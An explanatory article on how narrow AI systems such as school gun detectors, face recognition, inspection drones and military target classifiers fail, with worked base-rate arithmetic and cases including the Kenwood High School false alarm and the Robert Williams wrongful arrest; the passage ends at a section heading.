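# How narrow AI systems fail in surveillance, infrastructure and defence

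## What a narrow autonomous system is and the ways it can fail

A narrow AI system is software, often with a machine attached, that does one kind of task in a limited range of conditions. Examples include a camera network that looks for guns in a school corridor, a drone that photographs power lines, a robot arm that lifts car doors off a conveyor, and a missile that finds a radar transmitter and flies into it. Such a system is autonomous to the extent that it acts without waiting for instructions from a person. Armies have had weapons that pick their own targets for decades, but some other systems depend on recent image-recognition software. Mistakes by these systems can lead to injuries, blackouts or wrongful arrests.

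Narrow AI is usually contrasted with general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research with advisers from more than 30 countries, defines narrow AI as AI built for a single task, or for a handful of closely related ones, like playing chess or ranking search results. It defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a variety of tasks.

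The difference between narrow and general-purpose systems is one of degree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems but includes robotic actions among the things a general-purpose model may handle. Bengio and colleagues class several robot-control models as general-purpose. They also include AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, because researchers can adapt it to several jobs. A warehouse robot could therefore be narrow or general-purpose, depending on the model inside it. Some products combine both kinds of system. MetaConstellation, a military data platform from Palantir, combines image recognition that tracks vehicles with a language interface that takes questions in plain English.

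Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) conclude from this variety, in *Stop Saying "AI"*, that critics should name the particular system they mean, because a criticism of one often does not apply to another. For example, false matches and ethnic bias are serious worries for a face-recognition service but matter much less for software that transcribes intercepted radio calls. That software is more likely to fail by flagging a local idiom as suspicious.

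### The loop

The drone, the gun detector and the factory robot all repeat a cycle of sensing, classifying, deciding and acting. Military writers use a similar cycle, the observe-orient-decide-act loop, which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised to describe human decision-making.

On the power-line drone, for example, a camera, satellite receiver and distance sensor turn the surroundings into numbers. A classifier, which is software trained on labelled photographs, gives each patch of the image a score, say 0.93 for "cracked insulator", and reports a crack if the score passes a preset threshold. A controller then selects the next movement, which may be closer, onward or home. The motors carry it out, and the sensors take a new reading from the drone's new position.

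The gun detector goes through the same stages but has no motors. It takes in a video frame, scores the shapes in it, compares the best score with its threshold, and either sends an alert or goes on to the next frame. The alert is its only action, and any force that follows comes from the people who receive it. In the factory, sensors in the robot's joints measure the arm's position while a camera records what is in front of it. The software labels the object in view as a car door or something else, chooses a path and a speed, and moves the arm.

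Each stage takes the output of the previous one as given. If the classifier labels a worker's sleeve as part of a car door, the path planner will compute a valid path to the sleeve. Errors can also build up in the drone and the robot, because their actions change what they sense next. A drone that overestimates its distance from a cable moves closer, and if the estimate stays wrong, it moves closer again. This build-up is less of a danger with a gun detector, because an alert doesn't normally change the camera's view.

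### Operating conditions

The makers of every such system design and test it for particular places, weather, objects and uses. Engineers call these conditions its operational design domain. For the drone, they might be daylight, light wind, steel pylons and open country. Bengio and colleagues define reliability as consistent performance of the intended function "under the conditions for which it was designed". If a detector is said to be 99 per cent accurate, that figure applies to those conditions and is weak evidence of its accuracy in others.

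Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that AI systems are especially likely to malfunction in settings that differ systematically from the intended ones, even if the difference is subtle. A difference between the training data and the data met in use is called distribution shift. Conditions are fairly easy to hold constant in a fenced robot cell, but not on a street or a battlefield, where no developer can list in advance everything the system will encounter.

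### Where the person stands

Autonomous systems can be grouped by how much control a person has over their actions. A system has a human in the loop if it proposes actions and a person must approve each one before it happens. It has a human on the loop if it acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. The human is out of the loop if the system acts and nobody approves or interrupts its actions.

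The boundary between the last two is soft, and *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, treats it as a matter of degree. Its examples are the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence, which may allow human control but work so fast that a person can hardly monitor them or react. A stop button gives the operator little real control if she has only half a second to press it. How long the operator has, and what she can see in that time, is more informative than the system's label.

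In industry, human approval of each action still seems to be the norm. Interviewees for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to looser oversight. One, from the energy sector, described starting with full human control and gradually reducing it as confidence grows. This evidence comes from interviews, not from a count of installed systems.

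The vocabulary for weapons is more contested. The most common definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Software that only proposes or ranks targets for a person to approve is a decision-support system. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) notes that there is no universally accepted test for whether a weapon is fully autonomous, and that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum. Writers also confuse the categories, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, complained in July 2026. For example, *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons that a person only supervises, while the Pentagon treats semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons as separate categories.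 The official wording may also have changed, since a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

### Three classes of failure

Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into three classes, a scheme they credit to researchers at the AI company DeepMind. Invented failures of the power-line drone can illustrate each class.

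A robustness failure occurs when abnormal or unexpected input makes the system malfunction. Suppose the drone's classifier was trained on photographs taken between April and October. In January, ice coats the insulators. The drone's camera and motors work normally, but the classifier labels a cracked insulator as sound, and nobody repairs it.

In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator wanted. The utility sets the software to cover as many pylons as possible on each battery charge, so the drone photographs each pylon only once, from the nearest side. This doubles coverage but misses the cracks on the far side.

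In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. For example, a drone drifts towards a motorway. The operator's screen shows only the battery level and a green light, so she learns of the drift when a driver phones her. She presses stop, but the radio link has dropped, and nobody has tested what the drone does without it.

Arnold and Toner describe several ways that last situation can arise. A modern AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, and checking a sample of its decisions shows its average behaviour but gives little confidence about extreme cases. Its inner workings are hard to interpret, and its display may obscure important information. Operators who have watched it succeed for months stop looking closely. Some systems also act too fast for anyone to intervene.

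The three classes overlap, and Arnold and Toner say only that failures "often" fit one of them. In one of the brief's hypothetical scenarios, a tanker's vision system misses half-submerged debris on a foggy night, and the captain, who has become used to sailing without a lookout, stays on course. The brief classes this as an assurance failure, though missing the debris looks like a robustness failure that poor supervision then failed to catch.

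The scheme is still useful because different kinds of failure need different remedies. In another of their scenarios, an electricity company's software shuts down several power plants after simulated data accidentally enters its feed. The company adds a filter for bad data. The next summer, the improved software pursues high prices through a heat wave until dozens of turbines fail, because its objective leaves out wear on the equipment. The filter was a sound fix for the robustness problem, but it didn't change the objective.

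### Accidents, misuse and machines that work as designed

All three drone stories describe accidents, since nobody wanted the result. Misuse is the deliberate use of a system to cause harm, as when a burglar flies the same drone along a street to look for open windows. Intent is a separate question from the class of failure, and both can matter in one event. Arnold and Toner imagine insurgents who paint school buses with patterns that cause a targeting program to classify the buses as enemy vehicles. Human analysts then order the strike. The insurgents meant harm, the program failed on a deceptive input, and the analysts made a mistake.

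An early count suggested that deliberate harm was rare. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found some degree of malicious intent in 8 of the 92 incidents then in a public database. That count is now out of date. TIME found that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022.

Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as the failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. By that definition, the drone that skips the far side of each pylon has malfunctioned, even though every component does what the specification required. For explaining accidents, a narrower definition is more useful, in which a system malfunctions only when it departs from what its makers built it to do. A system can then cause harm without malfunctioning, either because its makers chose a poor objective or because they got exactly what they wanted,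 as when a missile hits the people its operators selected. Williams and Yampolskiy add that a machine that kills when it functions correctly is also much more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only when it malfunctions.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), listed malfunction among the causes of unintended attacks, along with human error, poor interaction between operator and machine, degraded communications, coding errors and enemy cyberattacks. Reliability is therefore not enough for safety, a point *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes in criticising the first *International AI Safety Report*. A drone that always keeps exactly two metres from a cable is reliable, but whether it is safe depends on how far the cable swings in the wind.

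Here, "threat behaviour" means conduct by a system that endangers people, whether the cause is ice on an insulator, a badly chosen objective, a lost radio link, an attacker's trick or something else. The term does not imply that the machine has hostile intent.

### What incident databases can show

Much of the public evidence about such events comes from databases that draw on the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the largest one. It defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, so harm from a system that works as designed also counts. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day picks out events with AI-related tags, and how language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (events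 that could plausibly have led to harm) and unrelated stories. The OECD does not independently verify the articles, so an entry shows only that a news outlet reported an event, though it often gives enough detail to start an investigation.

It cannot show how often such events happen. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a raw count mixes three things, which one can write roughly as a product:

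reported incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that get reported

Suppose drone flights triple while harms per flight fall by half. The number of harms rises by 50 per cent even though each flight is safer. If journalists also become twice as likely to report each harm, the number of reported harms triples.

Duplicates distort the figures further. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States and found 77 matches for 2025. After removing repeats and general stories about the problem, they were left with three individual cases. They treat database counts as a lower bound on the true harm, which is reasonable only if the counts have been cleaned in this way and the underlying reports are true.

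The gaps also follow a pattern. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit media reports. Only a very small fraction of the incidents in the press reach it, almost all through English-language articles, and the press prefers surprising or controversial stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) finds a bias towards large companies from the English-speaking world. The press will probably report a drone crash on a motorway but not a drone inspection that missed a faulty insulator. Military failures are even harder to find because so much about the systems is secret.

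Shifts in the mix of incidents need the same caution, because driverless cars can make up a smaller share of reports without having become safer. TIME reports that before 2023, driverless vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most in incident reports; since then, deepfake videos have outnumbered all three combined.

A few fields have better records. Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their top tier of evidence because they allow direct measurement. For AI in general, the European Union's AI Act requires providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but the authorities have no mandate to pool or publish the reports. Laws in California and New York cover only a few developers of the most advanced models. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports.

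## False alarms and missed detections in surveillance

A surveillance detector can report a gun or a wanted face that is not there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). Both errors happen even when the software is working normally, and whoever sets up the system has to decide how many of each to accept. Because guns and wanted faces are rare, nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is right about nearly everyone it checks.

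### From an image to an alarm

A computer stores a video frame as a grid of numbers that give each pixel's colour. A gun detector passes these numbers through a neural network, which is a long series of multiplications and additions. During training, an algorithm adjusts the multipliers until labelled pictures of guns produce high scores and other pictures produce low ones. Scores lie between 0 and 1, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert, usually with the image attached.

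A detector's scores for guns and harmless objects overlap. A pistol half hidden by a sleeve might score 0.6, and a folded umbrella 0.7. The system reports both objects if the threshold is 0.5, only the umbrella if it is 0.65, and neither if it is 0.8. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed guns, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the owner needs a better detector or better pictures.

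Three ratios describe how a detector performs:

false positive rate = people wrongly flagged / all people without a gun

false negative rate = guns missed / all people with a gun

precision = correct alarms / all alarms

Vendors like to quote the first two, but a guard who has just received an alert needs the third.

### Why most alarms are false when the target is rare

Suppose 100,000 people a day walk past the cameras in a large railway station, and one of them carries a gun. The detector catches 95 per cent of guns and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. On an average day:

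correct alarms = 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

false alarms = 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100

precision = 0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9 per cent

Over 20 days the guards would get about 2,000 false alarms and 19 correct ones, and one gun would get through. The false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is the share of harmless people who set off an alarm. It does not mean that 99.9 per cent of alarms are right. There are many false alarms because the detector scans 99,999 harmless people a day. If one person in 100 carried a gun, the same detector would raise 950 correct alarms and 99 false ones a day, and its precision would be 91 per cent.

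Moving the threshold helps less than one might hope. These invented figures show three settings of the same detector at the station:

| Threshold | Guns caught | Others flagged | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| High | 70% | 0.01% | 10 | 6.5% |

At the high setting, the guards get only ten false alarms a day, but three in ten guns go undetected, and most alarms are still false.

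The number of false alarms also depends on whether the error rate is per person, as in the example, or per frame, as in a camera system. Software that checked one frame a second from each of 7,000 cameras during a seven-hour school day would score about 176 million frames. An error rate of one in a million frames would produce about 176 false flags a day. Many of these would belong to the same incident, because neighbouring frames look almost the same, but reviewing them could still keep several people busy.

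### When an alarm justifies action

An alarm that is probably false may still deserve a response, depending on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that the target is real, C_FP the cost of acting on a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of ignoring a real target. Assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C_FP

expected cost of not acting = p × C_FN

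Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN. Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the rule is to act if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

How high p, the probability that an alarm is real, must be depends on the response. Suppose that ignoring a real gun does 10,000 units of harm and that looking at a harmless picture does 1. A guard should then look whenever p is above 1/10,001, or about 0.01 per cent. Sending armed police to a harmless teenager does much more harm, because it frightens him and could get him shot. If that harm is 200 units, p has to exceed 200/10,200, or about 2 per cent. The average alarm at the station has a probability of 0.9 per cent, which justifies looking at the picture but not sending armed police before someone has looked.

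The rule is simple, but the costs are hard to agree on, and the people who choose the threshold are seldom the ones who are handcuffed. The rule also assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If the police would arrive in time to prevent only half of it, C_FN falls to 5,000 and the threshold for sending them rises to about 4 per cent.

The rule needs a probability, but a detector's score may not be one. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often the target is present, so that 90 per cent of the cases it scores at 0.9 contain the target. Engineers can check this by grouping past cases by score and counting the real targets in each group. If only 30 per cent of the cases scored at 0.9 contained the target, they can have the software report 0.3 instead.

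A detector calibrated in the laboratory can be miscalibrated in use. Suppose developers calibrate a gun detector on pictures, half of which show guns. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that a gun is present. If only one in 100,000 pictures at the station shows a gun, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99,999, a probability of about 0.009 per cent. An operator who reads the score as "90 per cent" overstates the probability ten-thousandfold. Recalibrating on the station's own footage would help, but real guns appear so rarely that collecting enough examples could take years. Neural networks can also be overconfident on unfamiliar input.

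### The alert at Kenwood High School

On October 20, 2025, a false alarm brought armed police to Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The county's schools use Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects resembling firearms. Taki Allen, 16, was eating a bag of crisps outside the school while he and friends waited for a ride home from football practice.

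The program seems to have reacted more to Allen's hand than to the bag. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The Banner, a local news site, reported that Maryland's Inspector General for Education reviewed the case in November 2025 and attributed the alert to the hand's movement, position and angle. A company spokesperson also cited the lighting on the bag as a cause. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the students' lawyers allege the software put the probability of a gun at 90 per cent.

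Omnilert's monitoring staff looked at the image first and passed it on. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the district's safety managers and a school-safety official with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it, which should have ended the matter under the district's procedure.

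But 15 people had received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The district sends these alerts to principals and other staff only to keep them informed. Kenwood's principal opened hers as a text message, followed the link to the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", although three people had already dismissed the shape in the video.

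Allen told the television station WMAR that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (*State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*). The principal noticed the cancellation only after talking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

The detector produced a false positive, which human reviewers corrected within two minutes. The armed response came from a failure to pass on that correction, an assurance failure in Arnold and Toner's terms. Omnilert maintains that its system operated as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. Government Technology reported that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also defended the program. Their defence is reasonable for the detector, since a low threshold followed by a human check is bound to produce false alarms. It is weaker for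 the whole arrangement, which sent alarming pictures to people who had no part in checking them and made the cancellation easy to miss.

According to the inspector general's figures, monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than 4 flagged objects in 10,000 led to a justified police call. As Matthews points out, some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the students' lawsuit goes too far in claiming that more than 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. Still, a 90 per cent score is hard to reconcile with this record, although checking the calibration properly would require the scores of all the other alerts.

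Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and does not consider a person's race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because a detector can make more mistakes on dark-skinned hands even if race is not an input. Testing for such bias requires comparing false alarms between groups. Apart from the software, Davis also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students.

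The inspector general could not verify the district's claim that it had trained its administrators before switching the system on, because the district supplied no attendance logs. The review recommended training twice a year, reconsidering how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that November. A year later, on November 17, 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and several officials. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the students want a court to bar the county and its schools from using such detectors until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations.

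### How well gun detectors work

Besides the false alarm at Kenwood, the county had one at Parkville High School in 2025. Staff relocated students after an alert, and police then found no threat, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025).

Missed guns are harder to count than false alarms because a detector keeps no record of what it fails to detect. The best-known alleged case is the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville. A 17-year-old killed a fellow student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. An injured student sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its system was running but did not detect the handgun before the first shots. The student's lawyers argue that the company did not adequately disclose how much detection depends on camera placement, lighting, distance and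 the visibility of the weapon. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

No camera system can detect a gun that is out of view, such as one in a bag. A vendor may leave hidden guns out of a test and report a low false negative rate, but each hidden gun is still a miss for a school that uses the system.

Little independent evidence exists on the accuracy of camera-based gun detectors, and no independent test of their error rates seems to be public, although Omnilert has put its detector in more than 600 schools. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report to the state legislature, surveyed all 24 of the state's school systems, four of which used AI video detection. According to the report, none of the detection technologies in use is 100 per cent accurate, alerts for harmless objects are "not uncommon",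 and a person has to verify every alert. The center deferred its technical evaluation to a final report due by December 1, 2026.

The detectors do sometimes find guns. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026), an article in the security trade press, reports that one school district's system identified six real firearms. Seven Maryland school systems told the state that weapon detection had made their schools safer, and some reported a strong deterrent effect, though their answers covered metal detectors as well as cameras. The Maryland center nevertheless concluded that no definitive research shows that such systems reduce incidents. Finding six guns is a good result, but judging that district's system also requires knowing how many guns it missed and how many false alarms it raised.

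### Searching for a face

A gun detector only has to recognise a type of object, whereas face recognition has to tell one person from another. In a one-to-one comparison, as when someone unlocks a phone, the software compares a face with one stored face. In a one-to-many search, it compares a probe image, such as a still from a shop's camera, with every picture in a gallery. The software turns each face into a list of numbers called a template and scores the probe's template for similarity to each of the others. It returns the pictures that score above the threshold, or a fixed number of the best matches.

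Larger galleries produce more false matches, simply because there are more chances to be wrong. If any two different people have a probability f of matching by mistake, then for someone who is not in a gallery of N pictures

probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose the false match rate, f, is one in a million per comparison. The probability of at least one false match in a search is then about 0.2 per cent with a watchlist of 2,000 people and nearly 10 per cent with 100,000. The UK's Police National Database lets officers search about 19 million custody photographs, which at this rate would produce an average of about 19 false matches per search. These probabilities assume that the comparisons are independent, which is only roughly true, since a blurred probe image can resemble many people at once. Police can raise the match threshold for a large gallery, but they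 will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

Live face recognition, in which cameras scan a crowd for people on a watchlist, usually produces few false matches per face because the watchlist is small. A UK government record, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, describes three days at Holyhead with a watchlist of 1,942 people and a threshold of 0.64. The system scanned 2,038 faces, making about four million comparisons, and raised no alerts. A false match rate of one in a million comparisons would have produced about four false alerts, so the true rate at that threshold was probably lower. Nobody knows whether the system missed a wanted person who walked past.

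Police using live facial recognition (LFR) in London's rail stations scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. They got one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The city's Metropolitan Police has had more success. Gikay (2026), in a response to a government consultation, cites the force's annual report for over 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year, and argues that bans would prevent police from gathering the evidence needed for good regulation. The arrests are a real benefit, but even with a low overall error rate, the errors may fall mostly on a few groups. Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), by the ICO, the UK's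 data protection regulator.

### Unequal error rates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that developers submit. It has found that false positive rates can differ between demographic groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred, according to *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software. Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reported that the demographic disparities persisted in NIST's one-to-one results of September 2026, although the leading algorithms had changed.

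Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm behind the Police National Database's face search, which police use daily. It measured how often a search for someone not in the gallery still returns a candidate. Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* gives the rates as 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026) gives a rate of 9.9 per cent for Black women, which appears to come from the same test.

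The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test notes that when the right person was in the gallery, the search returned a match over 99 per cent of the time. The share of results that are wrong also depends on the base rate, which here is the proportion of suspects who are in the gallery. Suppose police search for 1,000 Black suspects, of whom 100 have a custody photograph. The search finds 99 of these and returns wrong candidates for about 50 of the other 900. About a third of the searches that produce a result therefore point only to innocent people. For 1,000 white suspects under the same assumptions, the figure is about 1 in 275.

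The Home Office, the ministry in charge of policing, described the problem more gently in its summary, saying that the algorithm is more likely to include some groups wrongly in "a limited set of circumstances". It had bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia, and the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of that algorithm reports high accuracy at settings with no significant demographic variation. So face recognition does not have to produce the disparity found in the old system, and the choice of settings matters as well as the choice of algorithm.

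*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police forces had earlier resisted a more accurate version of the database search. They complained that it produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to keep using the biased version. An investigator with no other leads may well prefer a long list that includes some wrong names to an empty one. In terms of the threshold rule, the forces were giving little weight to false positives, which mostly harmed people outside the police.

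### From a match to an arrest

The Home Office and the police reply that no algorithm makes the decision. A trained operator compares the faces by eye, an investigating officer checks the result, and both have to treat any match as intelligence, a lead that needs other evidence. The police also reissued their training and guidance after the laboratory's test. The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but attributed this more to luck than to design.

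A police inspectorate has since found that the safeguards don't always work. According to the Guardian's account of its November 2026 report, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence. Others acted on possible matches without making enough further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Some users had uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors looked only at searches made after an event, not at live recognition.

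The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, which Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2020, shows how such lapses can combine. In October 2018 a security camera recorded a man stealing several watches from a shop. Michigan's state police searched tens of millions of photographs for a match to a poor-quality still from the video, and the search returned Williams's driving licence photograph. The report to the Detroit police warned that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

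Detectives then put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had not witnessed the theft and had seen the thief only in the same video. The line-up added little new evidence, because the search had selected Williams for his resemblance to the man in the footage and the contractor chose him for the same reason. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When the detectives showed him the still, he held it beside his face to show that it was someone else.

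Prosecutors dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, the Detroit police agreed not to arrest anyone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence.

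## Unfamiliar and deceptive inputs

A detector that misses 5 per cent of guns in a bright corridor may miss half of them in a dim car park, and its output may not show that it has become less accurate. Weather, new terrain or a new camera can cause such a drop in accuracy, and an opponent can cause one deliberately.

### How the data can change

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y its correct label, such as "lorry". The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of image and label occurs. Distribution shift can then be written as

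P_train(x, y) ≠ P_use(x, y)

The joint distribution can be broken down in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of a label given an image, and P(x | y) is the probability of an image given a label. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, classifies shifts by which of these probabilities changes.

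In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, a drone's classifier may have learned to recognise lorries from summer photographs and then be used on snow-covered lorries. The correct label is still "lorry", but few of the training images showed lorries in snow.

In a label shift, the base rates P(y) change, but each kind of object looks the same as before. The gun detector at the station had this problem because it was calibrated on a set of pictures in which half showed guns. A drone's classifier trained on equal numbers of tanks and vans will mistake too many vans for tanks over an ordinary town, where tanks are rare.

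In a concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, so P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not. For example, a warehouse camera system might learn to label anyone in the yard after ten at night as an intruder. If the company then starts a night shift, the pictures look the same, but the correct label is now "employee".

Finally, an object may belong to no class in the training data. For example, a camera system trained to tell birds from quadcopters may film a fixed-wing drone. Hodge and colleagues count new classes as a form of label shift, but these cases deserve separate treatment because the correct label isn't among the classifier's options.

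Several of these changes usually happen together. A drone that moves from a desert to a northern city meets different light, a larger share of civilian vehicles and some vehicle types it has never seen. Inputs can be unfamiliar even when a system stays within its operating conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's operating conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the car may also fail to read it if the training pictures hardly ever showed it.

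### Why an unknown object gets a familiar name

A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to choose one of them. It first computes a raw score z for each label and then usually converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With three labels, the probability of label i is

p_i = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + e^(z_3))

Suppose a drone's classifier has the labels "car", "lorry" and "tank", and the drone flies over a combine harvester. The harvester is large, runs on tracks and has a long unloading pipe, which looks a little like a gun barrel. The invented scores below turn into these probabilities:

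| Label | Score z | e^z | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% |
| Lorry | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% |
| Tank | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% |

The three probabilities have to add up to 100 per cent, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores. If all three were six points lower, because the image fitted every label worse, the tank would still get 93.6 per cent. The figure therefore means only that the harvester looks much more like a tank than like a car or a lorry, and it may not look much like any of them.

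Developers can add a label for "other", but the classifier learns that label from the examples they supply, which may not include harvesters. Many detectors can also report nothing when every score is below a threshold, but a score of 93.6 per cent would pass most thresholds.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a similar effect in synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. He trained a network on 40 types of civilian vehicle. The training images showed 30 types from two viewing angles, 45 degrees apart, and the other ten from only one. When tested on those ten types at the missing angle, the network identified 9.0 per cent of the images correctly and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30 types it had seen from both angles.

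When none of the 40 types had training images at that angle, accuracy was 22.4 per cent. Adding images for 30 of them therefore lowered accuracy on the other 10. Shaya suggests that the network learned to treat the angle itself as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. It identified those 30 types correctly 69 per cent of the time, so a user who tested it only on them would not have noticed the problem. He calls the wrong answers confident, but the paper reports only the labels, not their probabilities.

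### Measured losses on new ground

Shaya also tested the network on unfamiliar scenes. After training on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, it recognised 96.8 per cent of vehicles in other images from those scenes. In factory, urban and woodland scenes it recognised 22.8 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. The first figure probably overstates the network's accuracy, because radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and such images may have been divided between the training and test sets.

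Part of the cause was that the network had learned the ground along with the vehicles. When Shaya blanked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent. He also tried the reverse on MSTAR, a set of military vehicle images that researchers have used as a benchmark for over 25 years, by removing the vehicle and leaving only a thin frame of background. A network still picked the right vehicle out of ten 73.3 per cent of the time. A score of 99 per cent on MSTAR, which is now normal, is therefore weak evidence that a network can recognise a tank somewhere else. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

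*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of public, civilian detectors on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The frames showed people and vehicles, including tanks and howitzers, and the detectors only had to find each object and label it a person or a vehicle. The best detector scored 29.3 per cent for average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 per cent that is higher when a detector finds more targets, raises fewer false alarms and draws its boxes more accurately.

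Liezenga and colleagues then trained the detectors further on drone footage of Chinese cities. For the detector with the best overall score, this raised the score on aerial views from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent but lowered the score on ground-level views from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent. They conclude that training on military images is still crucial. That is plausible, but they had not yet trained a detector on such images, so the study doesn't show how much this would help. Some of the low scores came from harmless disagreements, such as a box that left out the gun barrel.

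### New cameras and bad weather

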